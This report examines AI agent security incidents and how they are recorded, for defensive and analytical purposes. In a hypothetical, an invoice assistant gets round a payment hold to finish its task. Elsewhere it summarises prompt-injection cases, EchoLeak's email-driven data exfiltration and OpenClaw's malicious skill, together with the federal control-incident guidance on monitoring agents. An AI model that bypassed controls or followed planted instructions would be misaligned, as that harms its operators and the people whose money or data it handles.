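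The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 high. The messaging connections repeatedly identified senders by details that senders could change. The command filter relied on a command's text to detect danger, and researchers defeated it in several unrelated ways. OpenClaw never enforced the sandbox's isolation itself, so the strength of that isolation depended on how each user had configured the container software. A developer of ordinary web applications would recognise all of these problems.

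In one less familiar case, a malicious skill acted through the instructions the model reads, so the command filter was never triggered. Suwansathit and colleagues divide attacks on OpenClaw into six stages. They take five from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and add one, manipulating the model's context, for which they find no equivalent there.

The 2.3% share for the model's context is a poor measure of how much prompt injection matters. People file advisories for faults that a developer can fix, and a model can follow a planted instruction without any such fault. Suwansathit and colleagues consider the context important despite the low count. OpenClaw was also unusual because it attracted more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, before it had a mature process for handling reports, and its first 73 advisories came from one coordinated audit. The numbers therefore partly reflect where researchers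 chose to look, but they still show that an agent's developers can leave much conventional security work undone.

Fixing the flaws one at a time may not be enough, because each part of OpenClaw applies its own trust rules. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that, as a result, attacks that cross several parts can still work after any one of them is fixed. Application security also remedies this problem by enforcing one policy at every boundary.

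### The incidents behind OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP based the ranking in its 2026 language-model list on practitioners' votes and on incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records, and software classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) as detailed enough to sort. The votes counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the records for one-quarter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the list at length, gives the same figures. OWASP's announcement mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents".

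The project leaders gave the records only a quarter of the weight so that one noisy year could not override the practitioners' votes. That was still enough to move an entry when the votes and records differed widely.

The practitioners' rankings and the records differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom for practitioners and near the top in the records. It rose from ninth to seventh. A wrong answer used to mislead mainly the person reading it, but with an agent it can lead directly to a wrong action. Both the practitioners' rankings and the records supported the rise of excessive agency.

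Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on the records alone, Infosecurity Magazine reports, but the votes kept it first. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop injection. Invicti treats the low count as a sign that defences work, but the count would also be low if attackers preferred easier methods, or if victims never discovered that an email had misled their assistant.

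Some of the records are also not incidents in the strict sense, since an entry in a vulnerability database shows that somebody found a flaw, not that anybody used it to cause harm. The list covers language-model applications in general, so an invented legal citation from a chatbot could count alongside an agent that deleted files. The records were a useful check on expert opinion, but they can't show how often agents cause losses or how large those losses are.

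### Two documented cases

In EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, text in an outsider's email could direct an assistant that had access to internal files. The attack combined this new failure with an old one, the automatic loading of outside content, which gave the data a way out. Web developers have restricted automatic loading for years, and OWASP's 2026 list now includes it under improper output handling. Researchers found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it and said it knew of no affected customers.

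Most of the controls that failed in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 were old. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intrusion began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the device, but by then the attackers had learned enough about the engineer and other developers to continue. Binance says the later stages involved sham job interviews, infected devices and "compromised internal AI tooling". *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that those internal tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

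The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. Even the hijacking may not be entirely new, because Binance's phrase could describe two kinds of attack. The attackers may have taken over the tool with stolen credentials, which would resemble the takeover of any internal program that many machines trust. Or they may have misled the model into acting for them, in which case the failed control was a new one.

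The response was conventional too. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. A North Korean unit was suspected, according to AP's *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026), but North Korea denied responsibility. Binance also said it had stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean attackers during 2026. A database of successful attacks would include this theft but not the 57 failed attempts, so it would be a poor measure of how well the company's defences usually work.

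### When an authorised agent causes harm

Companies usually decide whether to start an incident response by checking what happened against a definition of an incident. The definition shared by US federal law and NIST's incident-response guide, SP 800-61, covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems "without lawful authority", and violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that this definition doesn't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

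The difficulty is clearest in Anthropic's salary example, because the company may never have written a policy against combining documents that the agent was allowed to read. The difficulty is smaller when a policy exists. If a security policy bars the invoice assistant from paying held invoices, paying one violates the policy and fits the second half of the definition.

An earlier government definition of an incident had a different gap. SecurityWeek describes an exercise by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that focused on incidents serious enough to disrupt an AI system's behaviour and require intervention. That focus could miss an assistant that pays the wrong supplier while seeming to work normally.

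In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined the control incident as a separate kind of event, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be implicit, so the definition could cover the salary example. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a system or its information, and the same event can be both. A control incident can also happen outside computer security, as with an unauthorised financial transaction.

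"Instructed" includes instructions from an attacker. If an agent acts on a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, the agencies don't treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. The table applies the two definitions to the invoice assistant.

| What happens | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's email leads the assistant to pay the wrong account | Probably, because an attacker without authority has interfered with the payment process | No, because the assistant followed an attacker's instruction |
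| The assistant finds a way round a hold so that it can finish its task | Yes, if the hold is part of a security policy; otherwise unclear | Yes, if the action is significant |
| The assistant misreads an honest email and pays too much, within its limits | Probably not | Probably not, because it has bypassed no control |

The company loses money in all three cases, and at first it may not know which one occurred. To find out, investigators need the emails, tool results and stored notes that the assistant read before it acted, because they may not be able to recreate the failure by running the assistant again. The third case may belong with ordinary errors in accounting, but somebody should still be responsible for investigating it.

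### The ten practices of October 2026

The agencies' guidance followed a NIST workshop in May. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) cited the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for including AI in existing incident-response standards. Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) noted that AI can have different roles in an incident, such as the target of an attack or a means of deceiving people.

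The ten practices cover five stages. The examples in the last column are illustrations for the invoice assistant.

| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff. | Limit the assistant's tools, and rehearse the response to a wrong payment |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Raise an alert for unusual payments, and make sure the assistant can't turn it off |
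| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Save everything the assistant read, stop its loop and cancel its tokens |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent. | Remove false notes from memory and retest the payment rules |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Contact the supplier and the bank, and publish what other companies could learn |

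Most of this is established incident response, and the agencies present it as building on SP 800-61 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The advice under the first practice includes least privilege, restricted network access and a way to stop an agent quickly. Other parts are more specific to AI, such as limiting communication between agents and watching for channels through which an agent could copy a model's parameters. The agencies also want developers to define near-misses, where a control incident was foreseeable or imminent but didn't happen.

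The guidance has limited relevance to a company like the invoice assistant's owner. The practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although they say that companies deploying such agents may also use them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes where developers test models. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, notes that the cases disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test such models. The older cybersecurity definition is still the relevant one for the company's most obvious threat, a hostile email.

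Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, but the guidance is voluntary, so victims can't require developers to do either.

A company can begin preparing with less specialised advice. Saul (2026), who runs incident response for customers of Amazon Web Services, recommends four steps before anything goes wrong:

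1. List the accounts, keys and tokens the system uses.
2. Map where its data comes from and goes.
3. Describe how it fails, including how a compromise could look like normal behaviour.
4. Decide what staff can isolate without stopping the business, and what it would cost to do nothing.

In the workshop programme published by NIST (2026), Saul calls SP 800-61's cycle of preparation, detection, containment and review "proven", but says that each phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. For example, containment might involve rebuilding the invoice assistant's server from a clean copy. This would remove malicious software, but the assistant could then reload a false note from its memory and make the same payment again.

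### What better records would settle

Public records include some kinds of failure more often than others. Researchers can inspect an open-source framework such as OpenClaw, but a company's private agent may fail without anyone outside hearing of it. A theft of billions makes the news, while a few hundred pounds paid to the wrong supplier does not. Legal reporting duties also follow older categories, such as product flaws. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn authorities within 24 hours when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in a product. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems* that the law covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. A supplier could therefore have to report an exploited flaw in its email tool, but a company that gave its assistant far too much access might have nothing to report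 under that law.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the ongoing exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Both would help, since formal reports could give a more complete count of serious losses, and less formal exchanges could include the near-misses and blocked attacks that companies have little reason to publish.

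Records would also need to separate discovered flaws from attacks that caused harm, and to include the number of agents in use. Without that number, a rise in incidents could mean that agents have become less secure or that companies are using more of them.

Such records could test OWASP's explanation for the low count of prompt injections. If defences are blocking attacks, companies with weak defences should suffer many more successful injections per agent than similar companies with strong ones, and the well-defended companies should have logged many blocked attempts. If both groups have few successes and few attempts, attackers are probably using other methods. The comparison would also have to search for unnoticed injections, for example by checking a random sample of each agent's past actions against the emails and documents it had read.
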